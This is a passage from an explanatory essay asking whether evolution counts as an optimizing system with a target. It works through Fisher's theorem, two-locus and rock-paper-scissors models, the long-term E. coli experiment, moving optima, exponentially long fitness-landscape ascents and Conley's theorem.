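That target can't last if fitness means the actual number of descendants. At 1.1 descendants per generation, one cell would have about 10⁴¹ descendants after 1,000 generations, which would outweigh the Earth. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service point out in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?* (2011) that any type that persists without growing to infinity must have a long-run average growth rate of zero. On an absolute scale, every lasting species therefore averages one descendant per individual, whether or not selection has improved it. Tenaillon and colleagues could report a fitness of 1.42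 for their heat-adapted *E. coli* because they measured it relative to a fixed ancestor.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that seemed to extend this result to all organisms. It equates the rate of increase in a population's fitness with its genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics, but other geneticists could derive it only under special conditions. Price (1972) argued in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* that they had misread it. Fisher meant only one part of the change in fitness, and for that part the theorem is exactly true.

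To isolate that part, give each allele a number β, choosing the numbers so that adding up an individual's alleles predicts its fitness as closely as possible across the population. These numbers are the alleles' average effects, and the variance of the predicted fitnesses is the additive genetic variance, σ²_A. For a single gene of which each individual carries two copies, Birch gives the theorem as

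2 Σ (P′ᵢ − Pᵢ) βᵢ = σ²_A / w̄,

where Pᵢ and P′ᵢ are the frequencies of allele i before and after one generation. The left side is the change in mean fitness that would occur *if the average effects stayed the same*. They often don't, because an allele's effect can depend on which other alleles are common.

Suppose some plants in a field of bushes evolve trunks. A trunk always gives a plant an advantage over its neighbours, but trees shade everything around them, including other trees. The table gives made-up seed counts, relative to a plant in a field with only bushes.

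| Share of trees | Seeds per bush | Seeds per tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Almost all | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When half the plants are trees, the variance in fitness is 0.0025 and the mean is 0.90. If the plants breed true, Fisher's part of the change is 0.0025/0.90, a gain of about 0.0028. The share of trees rises from 50 to 52.8 per cent. But the extra shade lowers every plant's fitness by about 0.0083, so mean fitness falls by about 0.0056.

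Price describes selection, in Fisher's sense, as improving a species' fit to the conditions that existed an instant earlier. Because those conditions keep changing, Price thinks mean fitness is about as likely to fall as to rise.

Birch rejects the view, held by some theorists, that the theorem reveals an upward push from selection which other forces then hide. In the tree example, selection itself produced the shade by making trees more common, so the shade is not a separate force opposing selection. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that selection cannot do this in such cases, because it changes the environment by acting, so Okasha's claim tells us nothing about the cases it was meant to explain.

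Once almost every plant in the field is a tree, each tree maximizes its own fitness given its neighbours, because a plant without a trunk would produce 0.70 instead of 0.80. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it doesn't require high mean fitness. Ecologists rely on something like it when they treat animals as if they were trying to maximize their own fitness.

Even this weaker principle has exceptions. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects people against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Where malaria is common, selection keeps both the sickle-cell allele and the usual one in the population, so some children in every generation inherit a harmful combination. Birch discusses a proposal by the biologist Peter Hammerstein that such states last only until a mutation removes the genetic obstacle. That may be right, but it depends on whether the mutation arises before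 conditions change.

### Two genes at once

Mean fitness can fall even when every genotype's fitness is constant. In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran analysed selection on two genes in a sexual population. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three negative results from that work: allele frequencies alone do not determine mean fitness, populations do not generally come to rest where mean fitness is stationary, and mean fitness can decrease from one generation to the next.

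A simplified model illustrates two of these results. Suppose each organism has one copy of each of two genes, and each gene comes in versions 0 and 1. Matched genotypes (00 and 11) have a fitness of 1, and mismatched ones (01 and 10) have a fitness of 0.8. When both versions of both genes are equally common, mean fitness is 1 if all organisms are matched, 0.8 if all are mismatched, and 0.9 if the four genotypes are equally common. The landscape of populations therefore has no single height at those frequencies.

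If half the population starts as 00 and half as 11, and each offspring takes each gene at random from either parent, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched and mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.95. Selection then raises the matched share from 75 to 79 per cent, but the next round of mating cuts it to 64 per cent. Mean fitness falls again, to 0.93, and eventually levels off at about 0.91.

That resting point is unstable. If version 1 becomes slightly more common than version 0, the population moves toward 11 and mean fitness returns to 1. A temporary fall of this kind is consistent with Flint's definition, which doesn't require a system to approach its target steadily. Moran's result about resting points is a more serious problem for the definition, because a population that stops below a peak has no tendency to reach it.

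Geneticists have shown that mean fitness rises reliably, and that stable resting points are its peaks, if selection acts on survival through a single gene, mating is random and fitnesses don't depend on frequencies. Birch notes that the result can fail if any of these assumptions is relaxed.

A population's average trait may give evolution a clearer target than its mean fitness does. Hastings (1987), in *Monotonic Change of the Mean Phenotype in Two-Locus Models*, studied a class of symmetric two-gene models in which selection favours one best value of a trait. In these models, the average trait moves steadily toward that value from any starting point, although mean fitness sometimes falls along the way.

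### Rock, paper, scissors

Selection can also produce cycles. In 1996 the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported one in California's side-blotched lizards, whose males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males hold large territories and take mates from blue males. Yellow males resemble females and sneak matings in the orange males' territories, which are too large to guard well. Blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Each colour does well when the one it beats is common, and over six years the most successful colour changed from blue to orange to yellow and back to blue.

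No fixed score can rise throughout such a cycle. Orange would have to score higher than blue, yellow higher than orange, and blue higher than yellow, which is impossible. But a cycle can be an attractor, and cycles count as targets in Flint's essay. Whether this one qualifies depends on whether the population returns to it after a disturbance. In the standard model of the game, each type gains g against the type it beats and loses c against the type that beats it.

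| Gain and loss | What the population does | Does it meet Flint's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| g greater than c | Spirals in toward equal shares | Yes, with equal shares as the target |
| g equal to c | Repeats one loop, but moves to a different loop after a push | No, like the satellite without thrusters |
| g less than c | Spirals outward until each type in turn nearly disappears | Not without mutation |

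In the last case, a little mutation keeps every type present, and the population can settle into a stable loop and return to it after a push. The two-trait competition model in the section on phenotypes also has a stable loop. Such a loop is a narrow target because it is a thin line through all the possible mixtures. The population counts as an optimizing system if the loop is allowed as a target set, but not if the target must be a best state. For the lizards, six years is roughly one cycle, which is too short to show whether they would return to the same loop.

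An attractor can even be a fitness *minimum*. Birch describes models in which a population evolves toward a trait value where every slightly different mutant does better than the residents. Competition for food can cause this. If medium-sized seeds are the most plentiful, birds evolve medium-sized beaks. Once all the birds have medium-sized beaks, a bird with a larger or smaller one faces less competition, and the population may split in two.

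### When evolution maximizes something

Evolution doesn't always maximize mean fitness, but it may maximize some other fixed quantity. In *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) worked out when such a quantity exists. They define the fitness of a rare type with traits X in environment E as its long-run growth rate, ρ(X, E). The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects its survival or reproduction, such as food, weather and other members of its species. The common types therefore help create the environment in which a rare mutant grows.

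Metz and colleagues require that evolution maximize the same function of the traits, ψ(X), whatever limits biology puts on those traits. They prove that such a function exists if and only if there is also a function φ(E) such that

sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ ψ(X) + φ(E) ].

A type's traits must combine into one score and its environment into another, and the sum of the two scores must determine whether the type spreads or dies out. If so, a type that beats another in one environment also beats it in every environment that these populations can create.

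One of their examples is a bird population limited by nest sites. Adults and young survive the winter with probability p, the survivors draw lots for nests, and birds without one disappear. If each nesting bird raises ψ young, a stable population is one in which the chance of getting a nest is

1 / ( p(1 + ψ) ).

With p at one half, this chance is 50 per cent if each nesting bird raises three young and 25 per cent if each raises seven. Evolution maximizes ψ, but as the birds get better at raising young, nests become harder to get and the growth rate stays at zero. Metz and colleagues show that whenever evolution maximizes a score for traits, it also minimizes a score for the environment, which they call pessimization.

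The trees fit this pattern if we compare only two types, because trees with trunks always outcompete those without. Selection increases the share of trees with trunks rather than seed production.

The lizards don't fit, because no score can rank their three colours, and neither do communities in which each type can spread when it is rare. In Estrela and colleagues' cultures, fermenters do best when glucose is plentiful and respirators when acetate is plentiful, so one number cannot describe the environment for both. More generally, Metz and colleagues find that evolution cannot split a population into lasting types if the environment acts through a single number. Selection that maintains such diversity, as it seems to in Maharjan and colleagues' *E. coli*, does not maximize any single quantity of this kind.

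Where the condition holds, evolution probably has an attractor too. Gyllenberg and colleagues note that asexual populations converge on the winning traits from every starting point. Metz and colleagues add requirements about which mutations can occur. If mutations make only small changes, a population may stop at a local optimum instead.

Rohr and Loeuille (2022) summarize several later studies as showing that evolution only rarely optimizes. Metz and colleagues also consider the condition for optimization special, and think that optimization is common in published models because of how people build them. However, their theorem can't show how often the condition holds in nature, and they say they have not identified which biological mechanisms satisfy it. Gyllenberg and colleagues acknowledge that optimization models seem to work rather well, but they attribute this to researchers testing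 them only in restricted settings.

### Free fitness

Even if no score for traits exists, some quantity may still rise in a larger state space. So far, the state has been the make-up of one population. We could instead imagine many replicate populations and define the state as the probability that a population has each genotype. Yoh Iwasa used this approach in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988) to define a quantity that never falls and is highest at evolutionary equilibrium.

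Its best-known application is to populations in which mutations are so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arrives. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that such populations have an exact counterpart in thermodynamics. In the simplest case, where mutation has no bias, the long-run probability of finding a population with genotype g is

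Q(g) = e^(βf(g)) / Z,

where f is the logarithm of fitness, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β grows with population size. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives β as twice the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. As *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains, biased mutation multiplies these probabilities by a further factor.

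Suppose one genotype is 0.1 per cent fitter than another. With an effective population size of 1,000, β is 2,000, and populations have the fitter genotype e² times as often as the other, or about 7 times. With a size of 10,000, they have it nearly 500 million times as often. If there are 100 less fit genotypes for every fitter one, the smaller populations spend about 93 per cent of their time on the less fit ones, because there are more of them. The larger populations are still almost always on the fitter one.

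The rising quantity follows from the data processing inequality. Let P be the current distribution of genotypes across the replicates. One generation of evolution applies the same random rule to P and to the steady state Q, so the relative entropy between them, D(P‖Q), cannot increase. Using natural logarithms and substituting the formula for Q gives

−D(P‖Q) = β × (average of f) + H(P) − ln Z,

where H(P) is the entropy of P, a measure of how widely the replicates are spread over genotypes. Because D never rises, the average log fitness plus H(P)/β never falls. This sum is free fitness. Any single population can still lose fitness by chance.

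*A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* states that the thermodynamic version applies only when nμN ≪ 1, where n is the number of sites, μ is the mutation rate per site and N is the effective population size. For the whole *E. coli* genome, nμ is about 0.001, so N would have to be far below 1,000. The formula therefore suits individual genes better than whole bacterial genomes. It also assumes a fixed environment, so *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* questions whether population size alone should serve as an inverse temperature.

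Iwasa's more general result, by contrast, applies too widely. It covers any Markov process whose steady state gives every state a positive probability, if we define a suitable index to replace log fitness. The logarithm of the steady-state probability always works as this index, so even a shaken box of coins has a free fitness.

The lizards would too, if we modelled them as moving from blue to orange to yellow and back, with a 90 per cent chance each year of moving to the next stage. In the long run each stage is equally likely, so all three have the same index, and free fitness depends only on entropy. If a thousand such populations all started at blue, free fitness would rise as they fell out of step, even though each kept cycling as before. A quantity that always rises is informative about selection only if its index is something we can measure separately, such as growth rate.

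### Is fitness the target or a measurement?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI, makes a different objection in reply to the common claim that evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that the trait itself is the target.

Sotala imagines someone breeding moths for light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 are light, 48 intermediate and 16 dark, depending on which two alleles of one gene they have. The breeder uses all the light moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each contributes 100 copies of the gene. The light allele goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness, the ratio of the two, is 45. The dark allele goes from 80 to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. Calling this optimizing for fitness would be odd, since the breeder wants light moths, and any colour the breeder preferred would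 have had the higher fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting. Changes such as soot on trees can reverse which colour birds miss, so Sotala concludes that evolution has had many targets rather than one.

One reply is that the criterion stays constant while the favoured traits change. A breeder can choose a colour at random, and animals of that colour will be fitter because the breeder selects them to reproduce. In the wild, by contrast, a colour spreads when it helps moths to survive and reproduce. Similarly, a program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may rely on a tactic early in training and drop it once its opponents learn the defence, but it is always rewarded for winning.

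Bacteria that leave more descendants become more common, even when the traits that help them do so change. In Sotala's example, making a toxin together with its antidote helps bacteria leave more descendants while most others are vulnerable. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, and selection removes the trait. Sotala concludes that evolution can reward exact opposites, and compares this to rewarding a Go program for winning and later for losing. The comparison doesn't work, because making a toxin corresponds to a tactic and not to the result of the game.

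The reply is therefore right that the criterion is constant, but that does not by itself define a target set, which has to be the same wherever the population starts. "Leaves more descendants than its rivals" compares types within a population, and the result can depend on which rivals are present. Metz and colleagues' condition describes when the criterion gives one consistent ranking of types, and the lizards are a case where it does not. The Go program has the same difficulty. Copies playing one another win half their games on average, however strong they become, so detecting progress requires testing them against a fixed opponent.

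Sotala's point that whatever gets selected has the highest fitness is true only if fitness is counted after selection. Expected fitness can be measured in one experiment and used to predict the outcome of another, and that prediction can fail. For example, the type with higher expected fitness sometimes disappears from a small population by chance.

### Does evolution move toward what persists?

Some people define the target more broadly and say that natural selection moves the world toward whatever persists. Organisms persist by reproducing, but a rock at the foot of a mountain also persists, so it too counts as a success under this definition.

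The mean-fitness formula also applies to rocks, because its derivation doesn't assume reproduction. Suppose half the pebbles on a beach have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each century of waves, and half have an 80 per cent chance. The average chance is 0.85, with a variance of 0.0025, so after a century the survivors' average has risen by 0.0025/0.85, to about 0.853. A rise in mean fitness among types with constant fitness is therefore not a distinctive sign of evolution.

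Pebbles also differ from bacteria because the number of pebbles can only fall. After ten centuries, hard pebbles make up about 76 per cent of the pebbles left, but nearly two thirds of the hard pebbles have gone too. If someone removes most of the hard pebbles, their number never recovers, whereas a few surviving bacteria can refill a flask. Mutation can also produce bacteria fitter than all their ancestors, but a beach can't produce pebbles harder than any it started with.

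"What persists" also has two meanings. If it means whatever is still here when we look, every process moves toward it, so the target excludes nothing and scores zero bits by the formula for target size. The claim is informative only if we specify in advance what will persist, for example by predicting that the birds best at raising young will replace the others.

The claim that evolution moves toward higher fitness is sometimes false if it means that selection makes populations more likely to last. Suppose that each plant in a field of bushes leaves one surviving offspring, just enough to maintain the population. Trees still spread, but a field of trees produces only 0.8 surviving offspring per plant, so it shrinks by a fifth each generation. As the trees thin out, enough light may get in to save the population. If not, it dies out because of a trait that selection favoured at every step,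 which theorists call evolutionary suicide.

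## How does the answer change with the timescale?

Because every sealed system eventually decays, Flint suggests that we could judge a system only up to a time T. For the square-root program, the choice of T hardly matters, because we reach the same conclusion at any time after the program finishes and before the machine fails. An evolving population is harder to judge, because the traits that selection favours can change while the population is still adapting.

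### A trait that follows a moving optimum

Let x be the average value of a trait in a population, such as beak depth, and let m be the optimum, the value that selection favours. The standard model is

dx = −a(x − m)dt + noise.

Each generation, the trait closes roughly a fraction *a* of its distance from the optimum, while chance events push it up or down. This is called an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and biologists fit versions of it to evolutionary trees when they look for adaptive peaks like those of the anoles. The fraction *a* is larger if the trait has more heritable variation or if fitness falls more steeply away from the optimum.

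If m is fixed, the expected distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−at), so it halves every (ln 2)/a generations. If m moves at a constant speed v, the distance grows by v per generation and shrinks by a times its current size. The trait ends up trailing the optimum by v/a, the distance at which these two effects balance.

Suppose a is 0.1 per generation, which gives a half-life of about seven generations. A population of birds starts with an average beak depth of 8 mm. The optimum starts at 10 mm and rises by 0.01 mm per generation, so the lag settles at 0.1 mm. An observer chooses 9.5 to 10.5 mm as the target.

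| Horizon in generations | Average beak depth | Is it in the target? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8 mm | Not yet |
| 40 | 10.3 mm | Yes |
| 200 | 11.9 mm | No longer |

The average enters the target around generation 13 and leaves it around generation 60. A fixed target is a fair description only if the population has time to arrive and the optimum doesn't have time to leave. If w is the distance from the starting optimum to the edge of the target, this means

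1/a ≪ T ≪ w/v.

For these birds the two limits, 10 and 50 generations, are close together. A suitable T exists only if the lag, v/a, is much smaller than w and the noise is weak enough that it seldom carries the trait out of the target.

An observer could instead include the optimum in the state and define the target as every state in which the average beak is within 0.2 mm of the current optimum. The birds reach this target in about 30 generations and stay in it for as long as the optimum keeps moving at the same speed. This meets Flint's requirement that the target set stay the same, because the set is a fixed diagonal strip on a graph of beak depth against optimum. But the observer can no longer use the target to predict how deep the beaks will be. The observer also needs to find the optimum without looking at the beaks, for example by measuring the seeds. Otherwise, every beak will seem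 to be near its optimum.

A population can fail to follow a moving optimum. *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026) models asexual populations whose optimum moves steadily. An infinite population always contains some individuals at the optimum, and all later generations descend from individuals like these. A finite population can lose them. Even its fittest members then trail the optimum, more of them die, and the population collapses at speeds that an infinite one would survive. If mutations have a typical size of 0.05 in the model's units, the simplest versions of the paper's formulas give about 0.071 as the highest speed an infinite population can survive. A population with room for 10,000 individuals loses its optimal types at about 0.048. So a population can fall outside the basin because it is too small, even if it has the same average trait as a larger population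 that survives.

The half-life is also constant only if a is constant, but selection tends to use up the variation it acts on. *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe* (2026) finds that after a sudden change in the environment, the shortfall in mean fitness shrinks in inverse proportion to time and is larger when more traits matter. For example, if d traits matter, the population starts with plenty of variation, and no new mutations arise, then its growth rate after t generations is about d/(2t) below the maximum. With ten traits, the shortfall is 5 per cent after 100 generations, 2.5 per cent after 200 and 1.25 per cent after 400. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so an observer can't use a single half-life to decide how long to watch.

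### Moths and finches

Naturalists first recorded a dark peppered moth in Manchester in 1848. Soot had blackened the tree trunks, which made pale moths easier for birds to find. By 1895, about 98 per cent of the city's peppered moths were dark. After Britain began to restrict smoke in the 1950s, the change reversed. At a site near Liverpool, the dark form fell from over 90 per cent around 1960 to a small minority by 2000. Between 2001 and 2007, the biologist Michael Majerus set out nearly 5,000 moths near Cambridge. Birds ate the dark moths at a higher rate than the pale ones, and the difference was large enough to explain the dark form's decline.

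The species breeds once a year. An observer who watched the 47 generations from 1848 to 1895 would have named dark moths as the target, while one who watched the 40 generations after 1960 would have named pale moths. Over the whole 150 years, the population left the pale state and came back, which looks like recovery from a perturbation, a reasonable description if smoke is a temporary disturbance from outside. If the state includes the colour of the trunks, a better target is a match between moths and trunks, which the population approached in both periods.

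The evolution of Darwin's finches has changed direction more often. Peter and Rosemary Grant began measuring the medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a small Galápagos island, in 1973. A drought in 1977 left mainly large, hard seeds. Most of the birds died, and the survivors' offspring had beaks about 4 per cent deeper than before. Heavy rain in 1983 produced plenty of small seeds, and selection then favoured smaller beaks. In the drought of 2004 and 2005 it favoured smaller beaks again, because a larger species of finch had settled on the island and was eating the large seeds. The two droughts moved the optimum in opposite directions, so an observer could not have predicted it from the weather alone.

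If the optimum swings regularly up and down with a period of P generations, the trait in the model follows with a fraction

a / √(a² + (2π/P)²)

of the swing. With a at 0.1, this is 16 per cent for a period of 10 generations, 85 per cent for 100 and nearly everything for 1,000. The population averages out fast changes and follows slow ones. An observer who watches for much longer than P could therefore treat the average optimum as a fixed target if the swings are regular and the target is wide enough. The finches' first 30 years did not look like that. In *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (2002), the Grants reported that body size and beak shape ended up clearly different from where they had started, in ways that nobody could have predicted at the beginning.

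### Eighty thousand generations in a flask

A laboratory can hold conditions nearly constant, so it is a better place to look for a fixed target. In 1988, Richard Lenski started the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) with 12 populations of *E. coli*. The experiment later supplied the ancestor of the heat-adapted populations. Almost every day since 1988, someone has moved a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium with a little glucose, which allows about 6.6 generations a day. *LTEE Updates* (2025) reports that the populations had reached 82,000 generations when the experiment restarted at Michigan State University that September.

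According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist in the late 1990s might have predicted that the bacteria would reach their optimum within a few thousand generations. Short experiments can still make it look as if bacteria reach an optimum that quickly. In *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations*, six lineages on an unfamiliar medium improved rapidly for about 500 generations, then changed little over the next 500.

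Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013) fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations of the long-term experiment. In both, w is the average fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The first curve,

w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431),

levels off just above 1.70. The second,

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095,

rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling.

| Generation | Curve with a ceiling | Curve without a ceiling |
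|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Over the first 20,000 generations, the two curves differ little, although only one of them approaches a resting point. To tell them apart, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 further competitions with bacteria from nine of the populations (*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, 2015). They left out the other three because the usual fitness test no longer worked on them. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent. The curve without a ceiling had predicted 3.9 per cent, and the curve with one only 1.3 per cent.

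The bacteria show no sign of having reached a maximum, even in a nearly constant environment. They can still meet Flint's definition, which allows targets with no upper limit, such as all the states in which a person has a high bank balance. A fitness of at least 1.5 is such a target, and according to the second curve, the average population reached it after about 13,700 generations. If the curve continues to hold, the bacteria will need about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, to reach a fitness of 2. A fitness of 3 would take about 20 million generations, or 8,500 years. Whether the bacteria meet the definition therefore depends on the chosen fitness threshold and timescale, and the curve gives no reason to prefer a particular value for either.

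The long extrapolations are uncertain because a curve can fit well even when we don't know what produces it. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that a slowing rise in fitness is, on its own, weak evidence for any particular model, since very different assumptions about how mutations interact can produce it. The populations also don't share a single curve. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than normal, and they were the fittest three at every time tested. The least fit population also improved the least between generations 40,000 and 60,000, although it seemed to have the most room for improvement. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it is stuck in a part of the fitness landscape with fewer opportunities.

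Whether fitness appears to have stopped rising can depend on how researchers measure it. One measure is the difference in how much two strains multiply between transfers. Another divides that difference by the number of generations the ancestor goes through in the same time. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) describes a hypothetical population in which the first measure levels off early while the second keeps rising. In the real data, both measures show the same long-term rise, but they rank the populations differently at almost every time point. Someone who only counted cells would not see an improvement, because the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, as *The stagnation paradox* points out.

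### Millions of years

If finches' beaks became 4 per cent deeper every generation, they would double in depth in 18 generations. Rapid changes must therefore mostly cancel out over long periods. The question is whether they cancel because something pulls the trait back.

The model suggests a test. If σ is the strength of the noise and the optimum is fixed, the average squared difference between two measurements taken t generations apart is

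(σ²/a)(1 − e^(−at)).

The variance of the difference in beak depth levels off after a few half-lives. Without any pull toward an optimum, it would keep growing as σ²t. With a = 0.1 and σ = 0.05 mm, the typical difference never exceeds about 0.16 mm. Without the pull, it would be 5 mm after 10,000 generations.

In *The Million-Year Wait for Macroevolutionary Bursts*, Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011) compared differences over time in this way, using over 8,000 data points on body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes. The data came from historical records, fossils and comparisons between living species. Over intervals shorter than about a million years, size often changed quickly, but the changes stayed within bounds and did not accumulate. Over intervals of one million to 360 million years, the differences grew with time. The best-fitting model combined bounded fluctuations with rare,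 large bursts of change. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations follow small shifts in local conditions, while the bursts mark permanent moves to a new way of life.

By this account, body size would usually appear to have a target region over 100,000 years, but over 100 million years the region itself would appear to move. However, the data come from different lineages at different intervals, and bounded change doesn't prove that the target is fixed, because an optimum that moves back and forth, as the finches' did, would also keep a trait within bounds. Also, no one pushed a lineage out of its region to see whether it would return.

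*Evolvability Predicts Macroevolution under Fluctuating Selection* (Holstad, Voje and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that such back-and-forth movement matters. Evolvability here is a trait's heritable variation relative to its average size, which determines how far one generation of selection can move the trait. In data on fossil and living species, traits with higher evolvability differed more between populations and, to a lesser extent, between species. This is surprising if each population sits at its own fixed optimum, because evolvability would then affect how soon a population gets there, but after thousands of generations it should no longer affect where the population is.

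Holstad and colleagues tested and rejected several explanations, and propose that populations continually track rapid fluctuations around a stable average. The formula for a swinging optimum shows how this could work. Doubling a from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the fraction of a 10-generation swing that the trait follows from 16 to 30 per cent, but barely changes the fraction for a 1,000-generation swing. Populations with more heritable variation therefore move further from the average, and two of them are likely to differ more at any given moment. If this is right, some of the differences between populations reflect recent fluctuations and would not last, so measuring each population once is not a reliable way to estimate its long-term target.

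### Peaks too far away to reach

So far, the target has either moved or had no upper limit. Even a fixed peak on an unchanging landscape can be out of reach, because the uphill route to it may be too long.

Take three genes, each with versions 0 and 1. Suppose that fitness rises along the sequence

000 → 001 → 011 → 111 → 110,

and that the other three genotypes are less fit than all of these. The only peak is 110, which differs from 000 at two genes. But a population at 000 needs four steps to get there, because at each stage only one mutation is helpful. With seven genes, the longest path of this kind has 50 steps, and the maximum grows roughly in proportion to the number of genotypes, which doubles with every added gene.

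Such long routes can occur in the NK model, a standard biological model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on those of K other genes. Kaznatcheev (2013) proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that even with K equal to 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long. A second result also covers populations that sometimes move downhill. It relies on a standard but unproven assumption in computer science that no efficient method can solve every problem that asks for a solution no small change can improve. Under that assumption, no evolutionary process can reach a local peak in a feasible time on every such landscape.

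Kaznatcheev extended this work in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019). Some of its landscapes have a single peak and no pairs of mutations that are harmful alone but helpful together, yet a population that always takes the fittest available mutation still needs an exponential number of steps to reach the peak. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, repeat one of its examples, in which reaching the peak with only 120 genes would take longer than the time since the Big Bang, even if a new mutation took over the population every second. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) shows that the interactions between genes needn't be complicated either, by constructing landscapes with exponentially long ascents from interaction networks that are close to simple chains.

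On such a landscape, the peak is an attractor in the mathematical sense, because a population would eventually reach it and would return after a small push. But at any realistic horizon the population would still be climbing, which *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) describes as open-ended evolution. Whether the population meets Flint's definition depends on what moving "toward" a target means. One reader of the essay objected that Flint must either require a system to reach the target or supply a way to measure its progress. If the system must reach the target, the population fails at every feasible T. If progress is enough, the answer depends on the measure. In the three-gene example, the first step, from 000 to 001, raises fitness, but the number of genes that differ from the peak goes up from two to three.

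Srivastava and colleagues stress that nobody knows whether landscapes like these exist in nature or how common they are. The models also greatly simplify real evolution, and the results concern worst cases, so a typical landscape of the same kind could be much easier to climb. In the *folA* landscape, for example, most simulated populations reached high peaks, although it covers only nine letters of DNA. The *E. coli* in the long-term experiment have kept improving, as they would on a very long ascent, but Wiser and colleagues derived the same kind of fitness curve from a model with no such ascent. They assumed only that lineages with different helpful mutations compete, and that each new mutation tends to help less as fitness rises.

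## If a ball rolling into a bowl qualifies, what does the definition exclude?

Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way down. If something this simple qualifies, the fact that evolution also qualifies under some descriptions may not mean much.

Dovetail's *Defining optimization* distinguishes two worries of this kind. One is that simple systems with real attractors qualify, although nothing about them is surprising or impressive. The other is that any system would qualify if an observer could watch what it did and then declare that outcome its target.

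### Reading the target off the outcome

Suppose the balls on a billiard table stop moving, and an observer says that their final arrangement was the target. Nothing in that one run can prove the observer wrong. The observer could instead rank the table's states in the order in which they occurred, so that every change moves the table up the ranking.

Flint's definition blocks this because it also covers runs that did not happen. If someone nudges a ball, the balls stop in a different arrangement, outside the announced target. The observer could add that arrangement to the target, but would have to add another after the next run. Suppose the table has a million distinguishable resting arrangements, all equally likely. A target that covers 99 per cent of future runs must contain 990,000 of them, which narrows the possibilities by only about 0.014 bits.

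The same test works on evolution. For example, pale moths returned after 1960, which showed that dark moths were not a fixed target. Replicate populations also help, because they show whether a target identified after one run holds for the others.

### How many systems have real attractors?

The worry about simple systems is harder to answer, because real attractors are very common. Charles Conley proved a theorem in 1978 that shows how common they are. Norton (1995) argues in *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* that Conley's theorem deserves that name.

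The theorem depends on a loose kind of repetition. A state is chain recurrent if a system can get back to it by following its own rule while someone adds small jumps along the way, however small we require the jumps to be. Norton illustrates this with a point that moves around a circle in steps. Let θ be its angle, with the top of the circle at 90°, and let α be a small positive number. In the first version, each step takes θ to

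θ + α cos²θ.

The added term is never negative, so the point always moves counterclockwise, slowing down as it nears the top or the bottom, where it would stop. A tiny jump carries it past each stopping place, so with two tiny jumps it can go all the way round. Every state is chain recurrent. In the second version, each step takes θ to

θ + α cos θ.

Now the point moves up toward the top from either side. A tiny jump away from the top only leads back to the top, so a point that starts halfway up can never return there. Only the top and the bottom are chain recurrent.

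Conley's theorem guarantees a Lyapunov function for any continuous rule on a compact state space, which here means one that is bounded and includes its own edges. The function strictly decreases along every path outside the chain recurrent states. On the second circle, −sin θ is such a function. On the first, the function must be constant, because a point that can keep going round has no overall direction. The function is uninformative when every state is chain recurrent.

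Norton also states the result in terms of attractors, which makes it directly relevant to Flint's definition. A state is chain recurrent exactly when, for every attractor, it lies either in the attractor or outside its basin. So if any state is not chain recurrent, some attractor has that state in its basin but not in the attractor itself, which makes the attractor smaller than its basin. A continuous system on a compact space has no such attractor if and only if every state is chain recurrent. Lewis (2025), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, reviews extensions to noncompact spaces and describes the theorem as a way of separating recurrent from transient behaviour.

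Many models of evolution satisfy Conley's conditions. The shares of a fixed list of types are numbers from zero to one that add up to one, so they form a compact space. The lizards with three throat colours are an example. In the standard model of their game, let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the three shares, g the gain from winning and c the loss from losing. The product p₁p₂p₃ grows at the proportional rate

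(g − c)(1 − 3(p₁p₂ + p₂p₃ + p₃p₁)).

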